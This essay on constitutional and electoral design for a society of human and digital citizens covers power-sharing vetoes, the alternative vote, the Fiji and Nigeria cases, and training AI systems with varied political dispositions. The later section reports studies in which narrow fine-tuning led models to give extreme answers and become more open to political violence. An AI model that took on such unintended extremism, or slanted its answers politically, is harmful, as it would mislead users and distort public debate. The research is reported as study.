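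Most reformers want to keep power-sharing but make it harder to stop. In November the SDLP proposed that if a party refused to nominate a First Minister or deputy, the next eligible party should do so, according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026). The party also wants to explore voluntary coalitions and rely less on designation. In response to an earlier SDLP proposal, the DUP's Jonathan Buckley said that a party can walk away whatever the rules say, as Slugger O'Toole's *SDLP Motion on ‘Equalising’ First Minister titles* (2026) reports. No rule can force a party to cooperate, but under the SDLP's November proposal, one party's departure would no longer remove everyone else from office. If that party represented nearly all digital citizens, though, a government that carried on without it would not be sharing power with them.

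### People who fit no category in Bosnia

Bosnia's constitution, part of the peace agreement that ended the war of 1992–95, recognises three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Each people has one seat in the three-person presidency and five of the 15 seats in the upper house of parliament. The constitution calls everyone else "Others" and bars them from both bodies.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged these rules. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour. It accepted that the rules had aimed to restore peace and that Bosnia need not adopt simple majority rule, but it found that power could be shared without excluding people completely. For example, the constitution could bar any one group, including the Others, from holding more than one seat in the presidency.

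Bosnians choose their own category, without any test of language, religion or ancestry, so a Jewish politician could become eligible by declaring himself a Croat. But choosing a category gives people little freedom if the constitution has already fixed which categories share power.

Later cases covered people whom the drafters might have expected to fit the rules. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* describes rulings in favour of a woman who identified only as a citizen, a Bosniak who lived in the Serb part of the country and a Serb who lived in the other part. The provisions were still in force when the court decided *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* in February 2026. Colleagues had nominated Zlatan Begić, an MP who identifies with none of the three peoples, to help chair the lower house, but it never voted on the nomination because he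 was ineligible. The parties that benefit from the rules have enough seats to block repeal.

In a constitution that divides power between humans and digital minds, emulations could be the "Others", those who do not fit neatly into either group. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Political Institutions* (2026), one MP described being partly unionist and partly nationalist. An emulated nurse might similarly feel that she belonged to both groups, but a rule reserving one presidency for a biological human and another for an AI system would exclude her.

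### A draft for human and digital citizens

**Membership.** Instead of classifying voters, a constitution could let candidates declare before an election whether they would sit as human, digital or neither. The nurse could stand under any label. But a large party could abuse this rule by registering some of its members in the other group. Suppose a parliament has 60 human and 40 digital members and uses Northern Ireland's test, which requires support from 60% of all members and 40% of each group. If 27 of the humans had registered as digital, they would make up just over 40% of a digital group of 67. The 60 humans could then pass any bill without support from any of the 40 digital members.

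Something similar, though with better motives, happened in Northern Ireland in 2001, when three members of the Alliance Party briefly re-registered as unionists so that David Trimble could become First Minister. Fixing labels for a whole term would prevent such last-minute changes, but not a switch planned before the election. An official register of human and digital voters would prevent both, but it would bring the problems seen in Bosnia.

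A third option is to have no labels and require two-thirds of all members to approve certain laws. Any 34 of 100 members could then block such a bill. This would protect a digital group with 40 seats but not one with 10.

**Subjects for a veto.** The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on their constitutions, thinks the main problem with Bosnia's veto is that politicians don't propose laws they expect someone to block. It recommends defining precisely which interests a veto may protect. Digital citizens could have a veto over bills on deletion, forced changes to their minds and their minimum supply of electricity. Humans could have one over bills on forced medical treatment and their minimum supplies of food, water and heating. Either group could veto changes to voting rights or to the limit on copying. A court with judges acceptable to both sides would decide whether a bill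 concerned one of these subjects.

Northern Ireland allocates most ministries with a formula that ignores whether members designate themselves unionist, nationalist or other. It divides each party's seats by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each of the largest results earns its party one ministry. Suppose two human parties have 35 and 25 seats, two digital parties have 28 and 12, and there are seven ministries. The seven largest results are 35, 28, 25, 17.5, 14, 12.5 and 12, so the human parties get four ministries and the digital parties get three. A mixed party would get its share in the same way.

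Fixed shares are more fragile. Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, who were about 18% of the population, 30% of the seats in parliament. Many Greek Cypriots resented this, and the system broke down in 1963. Lebanon based its shares on a population count, but the count soon went out of date. Shares that followed the digital population would avoid both problems only if a limit on copying stopped sponsors from creating more digital voters to gain seats.

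**Self-rule.** The Dutch pillars ran schools and hospitals with public money. Digital citizens could similarly elect a council to set standards for backups, repairs and the treatment of stored minds, while a human council dealt with matters such as fertility treatment and burial. The digital council could govern what happens inside a data centre, but not how much electricity or water the centre takes from everyone else. Its rules would also conflict with property rights where humans owned the machines, so the law might have to treat digital citizens more like tenants than ordinary customers. Either council could mistreat minorities within its own group. If one copy lineage controlled the digital council, other digital citizens would need a right to appeal to the ordinary courts.

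### One bill under the 60/40 rule

Suppose the same parliament of 60 human and 40 digital members, all honestly labelled, considers a bill to let the grid operator pause digital citizens during power shortages. The bill needs 60 votes, including at least 24 from human members and 16 from digital members.

| Version of the bill | Humans in favour | Digital members in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
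| Pauses of up to 30 days | 58 | 6 | 64 | Fails, with 15% of digital members |
| Pauses of up to 12 hours, after a backup | 46 | 17 | 63 | Passes |
| Pauses only with each citizen's consent | 21 | 40 | 61 | Fails, with 35% of humans |

All three versions would pass by a simple majority. The 60/40 rule forces supporters of the 30-day version to offer digital members something, and prevents digital members from getting everything they want with the help of a third of the humans. If the rule required a majority of each group instead, even the compromise would fail, because 23 of the 40 digital members oppose it. The lower threshold lets moderates in a group make a deal without their hardliners, though rivals may accuse them of betrayal.

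The effect of a failed bill depends on the existing law. If the grid operator needs permission to pause anyone, digital members can protect digital citizens by voting no. But if an old law already lets the operator switch off data centres for as long as it likes, blocking a reform helps humans. Digital citizens would arrive under laws that humans wrote without them, so a veto would protect them little unless the constitution also gave them basic rights from the start.

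A veto also becomes harder to justify as a group gets smaller. If only five of the 100 members were digital, four of them could defeat a bill that everyone else supported. That might be reasonable for a law on deleting digital minds, but not for one on airports.

### Can guarantees avoid making the divide permanent?

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they protect the weaker side by making the division more important. The Venice Commission warned that Bosnia's system encourages people to judge every proposal by its effect on their own group, and gives voters little reason to replace a bad government when the alternative belongs to another group. Critics such as Donald Horowitz therefore favour preferential voting, which can reward candidates who win support from both groups.

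Defenders can point to the Netherlands, where the three main religious parties fell from 49% of the vote in 1963 to 31% in 1972, and later merged. Dutch guarantees depended on how people voted and which schools they chose, so a group's share shrank as people lost interest in it. Lijphart later argued that power-sharing should generally let groups define themselves in this way. For digital citizens, this would mean giving ministries to parties and money to the institutions people joined, and using official labels only for the few vetoes that can't work without them.

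It can also help to give a guarantee an expiry date. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a share of cabinet posts, but only until 1999. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, joined the cabinet in 1994 and left in 1996. The guarantee did not mention race, but it gave white South Africans some reassurance during the most uncertain years. The permanent constitution contained no such entitlement, and democracy survived.

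But the weaker side may not accept defeat now in return for a guarantee that will soon expire. In the earlier calculation, resisting was worth 40 points to a group with a 5% chance of winning, and permanent protection that raised the value of a term in opposition from 2 points to 4 was just enough to stop the group from resisting. If the protection lasted only five terms, accepting defeat would be worth 31.5 points and the group would resist. For the group to accept, the protection would have to last at least 19 terms, or 76 years if each term was four years. But five terms would be enough if the group expected an even chance of winning once the protection ended, because accepting would then be worth 52.7 points.

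When a guarantee ends should therefore depend on how people vote as well as on how much time has passed. A country could review guaranteed shares of office every three elections and end them once most parties drew substantial support from both humans and digital citizens. An independent body would need to apply the test, since a majority could end the guarantee too early and the parties that benefited might never agree to end it. Protection against deletion should be permanent, because digital citizens would need it however well the parties cooperated.

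## Choosing electoral rules that reward support from both groups

A party that can win with human votes alone has little reason to seek support from digital citizens, even if its leaders are friendly to them. Centripetal design changes the electoral rules so that candidates need votes from outside their own group. This encourages candidates to compromise during the campaign, whereas guaranteed power-sharing brings the groups' representatives together after the election.

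In *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States*, Donald Horowitz wants a moderate majority party to need some minority votes to defeat a hard-line rival, because it can win those votes only by showing that it will compromise. He doesn't expect a permanent majority and a permanent minority to give up their separate parties. Benjamin Reilly argues in *Cross-Ethnic Voting* (2020) that people vote across ethnic lines more often than critics of Horowitz's approach believe.

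However, the United States Studies Centre's *Harris vs Trump* notes that politicians may lose more votes than they gain by moderating, especially in safe districts or where ethnic polarisation is entrenched.

### Two counts under the alternative vote

Horowitz and Reilly most often discuss the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, the candidate in last place drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the voter's next choice. This continues until someone has a majority.

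Suppose two districts each have 100 voters and three candidates: a moderate human, a hard-liner and a digital candidate. Digital voters prefer the moderate to the hard-liner, and all human voters rank the digital candidate last.

| Candidate | District 1, first count | District 1, final count | District 2, first count | District 2, final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-line human | 45 | 45 | 35 | 60 |
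| Moderate human | 30 | 55 | 25 | Out |
| Digital | 25 | Out | 40 | 40 |

In District 1 the hard-liner would win an ordinary election with 45 votes. Under the alternative vote, the digital candidate drops out and the moderate wins by 55 to 45. The moderate therefore has good reason to offer digital voters something, such as a ban on deleting stored minds. But the offer can't be too unpopular with humans. If four of the moderate's 30 human supporters switch to the hard-liner, the moderate still wins by 51 to 49. If six switch, the hard-liner has a majority on the first count.

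In District 2 the moderate would beat the hard-liner 65 to 35 and the digital candidate 60 to 40 in two-way contests. But the moderate has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, and the hard-liner then wins. The digital candidate would have won a plurality election, so here the alternative vote helps the candidate whom digital voters like least.

The difference is the size of the digital vote. A candidate with more than a third of the first choices can't come last out of three. If digital citizens cast more than a third of the votes and all rank the same candidate first, their second choices never count, so a moderate human candidate gains nothing by seeking them.

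Digital voters could respond by ranking the moderate first. If eight of the 40 in District 2 did so, the digital candidate would drop out with 32 votes and the moderate would win by 65 to 35. Copies of one mind might find this easy to arrange, but digital citizens would give up the chance to elect one of their own. Alternatively, the digital candidate could persuade 11 of the moderate's 25 supporters to rank them second, and win by 51 to 49. The alternative vote would then encourage the digital candidate to take more moderate positions.

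A different order of elimination would also help the moderate. Grofman and Feld (2004) compare the alternative vote with the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate whom the most voters rank last. In both districts that is the digital candidate, so the moderate wins both. But no digital candidate could win such a contest as long as humans were a majority and ranked digital candidates last.

### Fiji's experiment

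Fiji was the first country to adopt the alternative vote for national elections as a way to reduce ethnic conflict, according to *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?* (Fraenkel and Grofman, 2006). About 52% of its people were indigenous Fijians and 44% were Indian. After a 1987 coup, a new constitution reserved the office of prime minister for indigenous Fijians. By the mid-1990s the coup's leader, Sitiveni Rabuka, was working with the main Indian opposition leader, Jai Ram Reddy, to replace that constitution.

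The commission that reviewed it heard evidence from Lijphart and Horowitz, and its case for the alternative vote closely followed Horowitz. The final 1997 constitution mixed the two approaches. It entitled any party with at least 10% of the seats to cabinet posts. It also reserved 46 of the 71 seats for particular ethnic groups, whose members voted separately, and left 25 open to all voters. Voters could rank the candidates themselves or tick one party and accept its ranking, and 92% chose the second.

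In 1999 Rabuka's and Reddy's parties campaigned together and lost badly. The Labour Party, whose support was mainly Indian, won 37 seats with the help of two smaller Fijian parties, although fewer than 2% of indigenous Fijians had ranked it first. Its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became Fiji's first Indian prime minister. Vote transfers decided 18 of the 25 open seats. In five of those that Labour won, the decisive votes came from a Fijian party that opposed the new constitution and had ranked Labour low but the governing party even lower.

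A year later, armed Fijian nationalists led by George Speight overthrew Chaudhry's government. The army set the constitution aside, and a court restored it in March 2001. In the election that August, hard-line parties gained support in both communities. A new Fijian party, the SDL, formed a government with Speight's party, and Speight won a seat from prison. Moderate parties had often ranked the SDL just above Labour. The SDL won 12 open seats after transfers, and votes transferred from moderate parties provided the winning margin in eight of them.

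*Do Preference Transfers Assist Moderates in Deeply Divided Societies?* notes that Fiji used the alternative vote again in 2006. That December the army's commander, Frank Bainimarama, staged another coup, and the constitution he introduced in 2013 replaced the system with proportional representation.

### Did the alternative vote fail in Fiji?

Fraenkel and Grofman think it did. They classify each party as moderate or radical and compare how the two kinds fared. We calculated the third row below.

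| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates' share of first choices | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Seats moderates won, out of 71 | 23 | 3 |
| Seats if shared in proportion to votes | 35 | 15 |
| Transfers from moderates to radicals, as a share of all transfers in open seats | 50% | 40% |
| Transfers from radicals to moderates | 15% | 12% |

They argue that the system reliably helps moderates only if most voters already support moderate parties and voters rank parties by how close their positions on the ethnic question are to the voter's own. A hard-line Fijian would then rank the moderate Fijian party second, the moderate Indian party third and the hard-line Indian party last. In 1999 several parties ignored this order because they mainly wanted to remove the government, and in 2001 most voters chose radicals.

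A radical can win even when voters follow the expected order and most rank a moderate first. In one of their examples, a moderate Indian candidate has 34% of first choices, a radical Fijian 30%, a moderate Fijian 21% and a radical Indian 15%. The radical Indian drops out first, which takes the moderate Indian to 49%. The moderate Fijian drops out next. If that candidate's supporters prefer any Fijian to any Indian, the radical Fijian wins with 51%, although 55% of voters had put a moderate first.

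*The alternative vote and interethnic moderation* (Horowitz, 2004) replies that their theoretical model relies on extreme assumptions that don't match how parties and voters behave. Horowitz argues that under realistic assumptions about strategy, the alternative vote generally rewards compromise. He had also warned before the 1999 election that Fiji had too few open seats and that these were not mixed enough. *The Failure of the Alternative Vote as a Tool for Ethnic Moderation* (Fraenkel) reports that Horowitz later accepted that the system had failed in 2001, but blamed the unequal sizes of the constituencies. *The Merits of Neo Downsian Modeling of the Alternative Vote* (Fraenkel and Grofman, 2007) accuses him of retreating from his earlier claims and exaggerating the evidence from other countries.

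The shortage of open seats can't fully explain the failure, because moderates also did badly in the 25 open seats. All of these had mixed electorates, and 70% of the transfers in 1999 crossed ethnic lines. But how one judges that election depends heavily on whether Labour counts as radical. Fraenkel and Grofman classified it as radical because of its attitude to the constitutional compromise, yet Chaudhry had signed the final proposal, and Labour campaigned mostly on living standards. Someone who regards Labour as a party of workers and farmers could see its victory as the kind of alliance that cross-cutting cleavages should produce. The 2001 election is also a hard test for any electoral system, since it came so soon after a coup.

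Parties in Fiji did exchange votes without settling what divided their supporters. Labour and its Fijian allies had not agreed on the prime minister's ethnicity or on leases of Fijian-owned land. When Chaudhry decided to become prime minister himself, the allies rebelled within days. A digital party and a hard-line human party could exchange second choices to defeat a moderate government, then find that they disagreed about everything else. Requiring voters to rank candidates themselves would make such deals harder to carry out. But Fijian politicians had supported letting parties rank candidates for voters because they feared that voters would never rank anyone from the other community.

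### Papua New Guinea, where no group is large

Papua New Guinea provides more encouraging evidence. It used the alternative vote in its 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections, and ACE Project's *Electoral Incentives for Inter-Ethnic Accommodation* concludes that those elections support the case for the system. The country has more than 800 languages, and a candidate's own clan was seldom large enough to elect them, so candidates had reason to visit other clans and ask for second choices. *The rise and fall of centripetalism in Papua New Guinea* (Reilly, 2009) describes how former colonies tended to take over their rulers' institutions, in this case Australia's. Nobody therefore had to persuade rival groups to adopt the system first.

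After independence in 1975, the country switched to ordinary plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Many members of parliament then won with less than 20% of the vote, which a single clan could sometimes provide. Parliament later brought back a form of ranked voting, in which people rank three candidates, first used in a general election in 2007. Serious violence has continued, including dozens of deaths around the 2022 election, so ranked voting did not make politics peaceful by itself. The early elections also took place under Australian rule, when winning office brought less power and money.

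An electorate split between humans and digital citizens would look more like Fiji's than Papua New Guinea's, unless voters identified mainly with smaller groups, such as regions, occupations or copy lineages. If they did, candidates would need second-choice votes from several groups, and no single group would decide who was eliminated.

### Requiring support across the country

A country can also require a winning candidate to have support in many places. When Nigeria was returning to civilian rule in 1978, after a civil war and years of dictatorship, every group feared renewed conflict but none knew who the next victims would be. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, argues that this uncertainty let them agree on a rule that favoured none of them. To win, a presidential candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least 25% of the vote in two-thirds of the states.

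In 1979 Shehu Shagari came first with 34% of the vote. He won more than 25% in 12 of the 19 states but only about 20% in his thirteenth-best state. The Supreme Court accepted his victory by ruling, in effect, that two-thirds of 19 was twelve and two-thirds. The runner-up, Obafemi Awolowo, won 29% of the vote but reached 25% in only six states, so extra votes in his home region would not have qualified him.

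Nigerian parties have usually paired a candidate from one region with a running mate from another, as the rule encourages. Informal agreements to rotate the presidency between north and south may also explain this pairing. The rule didn't prevent the army from taking power again at the end of 1983.

Indonesia adopted a similar rule in 2002, and Kenya did in 2010. In Indonesia, a candidate wins in the first round with more than half of the national vote and at least 20% of the vote in more than half of the provinces. The provincial requirement has never decided an Indonesian election, so we can't easily tell how much it has influenced campaigns.

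Spread requirements help only where the two groups live in different places. Suppose the country from the earlier example, with 600 human and 400 digital voters in ten equal districts, requires a winning presidential candidate to get 25% of the vote in seven districts. A human candidate wins 90% of human votes and no digital ones.

| Where digital citizens live | Candidate's vote in each district | Result |
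|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all ten districts | 54% in all ten | Wins |
| In four districts with no humans | 90% in six, nothing in four | Fails to qualify |

The alternative vote instead needs districts that contain both groups, because candidates in a district with only human voters have no digital second choices to win. A country should therefore find out where its digital citizens live before it chooses between the two rules.

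### Voters without a fixed address

Many digital citizens could change districts without giving up a home or a job, so a party could move supporters into a closely contested district the night before registration closed. If they instead had to register where their hardware was, nearly all of them might vote in a few districts with large data centres.

Before Malaysia's independence, the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to defeat a Malay rival, and the two groups formed a lasting coalition. Horowitz recounts that later boundary changes packed Chinese voters into large constituencies where their votes elected fewer members, so Malay leaders had less reason to compromise with them.

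A lottery could assign each digital citizen to a district for several elections. This would keep every district mixed and stop parties from moving voters around. It works best with the alternative vote when digital citizens are less than a third of the electorate. At 40%, it would put every district in the position of District 2 above. It would also be unfair to digital citizens with local ties, such as a teacher at a school. They should be able to register in the district where they work after a year there.

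### When no candidate qualifies

If digital citizens live everywhere, the country could apply the spread requirement to groups instead of places. It would have to label voters as human or digital and count their ballots separately, with all the problems of official labels. If a president needed 25% of each group's vote, for example, the country would also need a procedure for elections that nobody wins.

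| Candidate | Votes from 600 humans | Votes from 400 digital citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 (55%) | 40 (10%) | 370 |
| B | 120 (20%) | 272 (68%) | 392 |
| C | 150 (25%) | 88 (22%) | 238 |

No candidate qualifies, though C comes close. Under the rules in Indonesia and Kenya, the top two, A and B, would go to a second round, where the candidate with more votes wins. If C's human supporters then choose A and C's digital supporters choose B, A wins by 520 to 480. The winner would be the candidate digital citizens liked least, and A would have known from the start that digital votes might not be needed.

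A better second round might include the two candidates who did best in their weaker group, B with 20% and C with 22%. If A's supporters also voted by group, C would win by 568 to 432. But excluding A would anger most humans, who had voted for A in the first round.

Keeping the old government in office until someone qualified would be worse, because a deadlock would benefit both the government and any group that wanted to block the other candidates. If 301 of the 400 digital citizens voted only for their own candidate, no other candidate could reach 25% of the digital vote. If there were only 50 digital voters, 38 could do the same. Requiring support from each group therefore gives a disciplined minority a veto, unless a second round can elect a candidate who hasn't met that requirement.

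### What incentives and guarantees need

Electoral rules that reward support from both groups work only if there is competition within at least one group, because a united majority can ignore everyone else. They also require some voters who are willing to support a candidate from the other group, and an independent body to draw district boundaries. Guarantees can work without swing voters or mixed districts, but they require a way to decide who receives them, a court that both sides trust, and a majority willing to give up some of the power it could win at the polls.

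Either approach is hard to adopt. Horowitz counted 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, of which only about 20 adopted any lasting form of power-sharing in central government, even on paper. Nine of these arrangements were durable, and at most six achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. Majorities usually accept guarantees only when they are temporarily weak, and try to escape them later. They accept incentives more readily when they are divided and one side needs minority votes, but even then agreement is far from certain. McGarry and Loizides (2015), in *Power-sharing in a re-united Cyprus*, find that centripetal arrangements were hard to negotiate in Cyprus even under favourable conditions.

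The share of digital voters would affect which approach could work.

| Digital share of voters | What incentives can do | What guarantees can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Decide contests in which humans are almost evenly split | Protect digital citizens from deletion whoever wins |
| 45% | Make a digital candidate seek moderate human votes | Reassure whichever side narrowly loses |
| 95% | Give humans influence if digital voters are divided | Protect human needs, if the guarantees survive |

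Under the alternative vote, digital voters who made up 5% of the electorate could decide a close race. If a hard-line human had 49% of first choices and a moderate had 46%, digital voters' second choices could elect the moderate by 51 to 49, so both candidates would have reason to care about them. If the hard-liner had 55%, those second choices would not affect the result. Horowitz expected the alternative vote to work in Sri Lanka with a Tamil minority of 10–12%, a much larger share, so digital citizens would also need rights that courts could enforce.

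**If digital voters made up 45% of the electorate,** a single digital candidate would never be eliminated first in a three-way contest with two human candidates. If the moderate human led the hard-liner by 28% to 27%, the moderate would win on the hard-liner's transfers without needing any digital votes. If the hard-liner led by 30% to 25%, the digital candidate could win by attracting six of every 25 moderate supporters. The digital candidate would therefore have the strongest incentive to compromise. Guarantees would be especially useful in this case, and perhaps easiest to agree on, because neither side could be sure of winning the next election. As in Nigeria in 1978, both might accept a rule that protected whoever lost.

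If digital voters made up 95% of the electorate, humans would have influence only when digital voters were almost evenly divided, for example between the products of two developers. Otherwise humans would depend on guarantees. A digital majority would have little electoral reason to introduce these, so humans would need to secure them while they still had many votes.

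## Giving AI systems varied political dispositions

A country could try to stop digital voters from uniting by training AI systems to differ politically before they became citizens. Each system would have a political disposition, a stable tendency to favour certain positions across situations. Some would favour low taxes and others generous welfare, so that every major party had both human and digital supporters. Emulations wouldn't need this training, because they would inherit the opinions of the people they were copied from.

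Varied training could remove the agreement among digital citizens that comes from similar training, but they might still agree where they share needs. Suppose 330 of 600 humans support Party A and 270 support Party B. If similar training leads 360 of the 400 digital citizens to support Party B, Selway's index is 0.54. If developers instead train 220 of them to lean towards A and 180 towards B, the index is 1. But the digital citizens might still vote nine to one against a cap on data-centre electricity, because conservatives and socialists among them need electricity equally.

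### Disagreement, neutrality and imitation

Developers could also make AI systems neutral, or make each one imitate its user. These designs would have very different effects on a vote about rent control.

| Design | How the AI systems would vote |
|---|---|
| Neutral | They explain both sides and abstain |
| Imitates its user | Each votes as its user would |
| Varied dispositions | Some vote for it and others against, whoever uses them |

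Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced terms for similar distinctions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts imitating a user as an example. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If that population is Americans and 55% of them support rent control, 55% of the model's answers will support it too.

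Distributional pluralism comes closest to varied dispositions, but it describes the range of answers one model gives, whereas an electorate is made up of many voters, each with fairly consistent views. For example, half of humans might want higher taxes, half might want higher public spending, and 40% might want both. If copies of a model answered each question independently at random, they would match the human figures on both issues, but half of the copies would want one without the other, compared with a fifth of humans. A copy that drew new answers every day would have no political disposition.

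### How developers could create the differences

Much of the political similarity among today's models seems to come from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that three families of models all moved sharply left after post-training, to near the average strong Democrat. Post-training also narrows the range of answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from those of Americans, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training.

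One way to create variety is to give different systems different examples during post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same small Llama model on two popular datasets. After training on real conversations with a chatbot, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on artificial instructions and answers, that share barely changed, but the share supporting immigration rose by 15 points. Developers can also choose examples for their political content. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes using this method to make conservative and liberal versions of identical models.

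Developers could instead give each system different written principles. Anthropic has had models use such principles to criticise and revise their own answers, then learn from the revisions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles but had similar political leanings. Principles such as "be fair" may be too general to make systems vote differently. Principles that put economic growth before equality might have more effect.

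A third method trains a system on people's choices between pairs of answers. One system could learn from farmers' choices and another from city-dwellers' choices. But Bhatia and colleagues found that such training rarely changes the values a model has already learned from examples, because the two answers in a typical pair express almost the same values. When they built pairs with clearly contrasting values, the training could change a model's values, though the effect depended on the algorithm. Farmers and city-dwellers would therefore need to choose between answers that disagreed about politics, rather than answers that differed mainly in clarity or politeness.

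### Matching the range of human opinion

Developers could also train directly on survey results. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a very small model and political questions from the Pew Research Center. On questions the model hadn't seen, its average distance from human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. However, a version trained to match answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) avoids retraining by generating the perspectives of different kinds of people when someone asks a question, and reports answers 8% to 26% closer to human ones than an earlier method's.

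For digital citizens, reproducing whole individuals would be more useful than reproducing national percentages. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (*Spectrum Tuning*, 2025) trained models on sets of answers, each from a single person. Given up to 21 of someone's answers to the World Values Survey, these models predicted another answer correctly 42% to 44% of the time, only two to four percentage points better than ordinary chat models. A developer who based a digital citizen on one survey respondent would therefore get many of that person's opinions wrong.

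A model can also estimate how human opinion divides without reproducing that division in its own answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. When Claude Opus 4.6 directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option, it put about 14% of people in the wrong category on average. The researchers also had other models answer as individual respondents and added up the answers. Chat models put 37% to 46% of people in the wrong category. Models without post-training did better, at 25% to 27%, but assuming that people chose every option equally often would have given 27%. These models clearly beat that assumption on a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors.

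Chat models also made the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, about twice as large as they really are. Digital citizens with these exaggerated opinions would divide along the same lines as humans, but might be more hostile to their opponents.

### Opinions that come in bundles

Some digital citizens should combine opinions that usually belong to different parties, such as support for low taxes and strict environmental rules, to make politics calmer. Such combinations may be difficult to train. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and mentioned no other subject, but each version's opinions also shifted in the expected direction on criminal justice, the environment, and even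 food and holidays.

When the researchers asked the right-leaning version open questions about social groups, 28% of its answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's. A version that had learned only a conservative taste in music, favouring country, gave extreme answers 51% of the time. The left-leaning economics version became more open to political violence. Someone trying to create a moderate digital conservative could therefore create an extremist by accident.

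However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the political content of training data made no particular difference to models' scores on a popular political quiz. The quiz may be too crude to detect the change, since its results depended on how the prompts were worded. Graham and colleagues found smaller shifts when they rewrote the economics answers in the tone of an ordinary assistant, so developers may be able to limit the spread.

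### Would the dispositions last?

A disposition set by an instruction may not last long. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a set of values at the start of a conversation and then asked it 100 questions. The influence of those values gradually faded towards neutrality. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports more stability in simulated conversations, where only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by a smaller Gemma model changed their position on a value.

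According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models kept their usual character when they discussed coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations about philosophy or a user's emotional problems. Political arguments might cause similar drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that models talking without a human return to whichever character their training reinforced most. If they do, digital citizens who talked mainly to one another could lose the differences their developers had given them.

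A political disposition instilled through post-training should last longer than one set by an instruction, because post-training changes the model itself. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference training wouldn't erase it. But they ended when training ended, and nobody has followed a politically trained AI system through years of work and friendship.

### Why developers aim for neutrality

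This proposal conflicts with current practice. *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an OpenAI test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, which counted a model as biased if, among other things, it presented a political opinion as its own. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides to check whether models helped both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%, though Anthropic used its own model as the judge. Anthropic also described training Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

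American federal policy gives companies a further reason to avoid political dispositions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer might satisfy the order by disclosing that a model had socialist leanings, but few agencies would want to buy it. In December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to include the order's requirements in their contracts. The order doesn't cover sales to private customers, but a company that sells the same model to everyone would have reason to make that model comply.

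These policies make sense for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because even a slight lean could affect an election. A digital citizen, by contrast, would cast only one vote. Human judges and civil servants often have to be impartial at work but can still vote as they like, and digital citizens could follow the same rule. Keeping the two roles apart would be difficult, though. If training on economics can change a model's views on policing, a digital judge's private political views might also affect the sentences it hands down.

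### How selection can undo a balanced start

The balance between political dispositions might change even if every digital citizen kept its own. Suppose a country begins with 100 digital conservatives and 100 digital socialists, and every copy keeps the politics of its original. If conservatives double in number four times while socialists double twice, there will be 1,600 conservatives and 400 socialists, and conservatives will have grown from 50% to 80% of digital citizens.

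| Conservative doublings | Socialist doublings | Conservatives | Socialists | Conservative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 25,600 | 1,600 | 94% |

A much smaller difference would eventually have the same effect. If one group grew by 20% a year and the other by 15%, the faster-growing group would reach 80% in about 33 years.

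Copying could skew the political views of digital voters without anyone intending it. For example, employers might copy the digital workers who complained least about long hours, and those workers might also tend to oppose limits on working time. Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run could override the values of existing governments and electorates.

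The government could restore the balance by creating 1,200 more socialists, but this would increase the digital population by 60%, and the gap would reopen if employers' preferences stayed the same. Limits on copying could give each disposition the same growth rate, but officials would then have to record every digital citizen's politics, which would give the government a list of its opponents.

### Is it wrong to design a citizen's politics?

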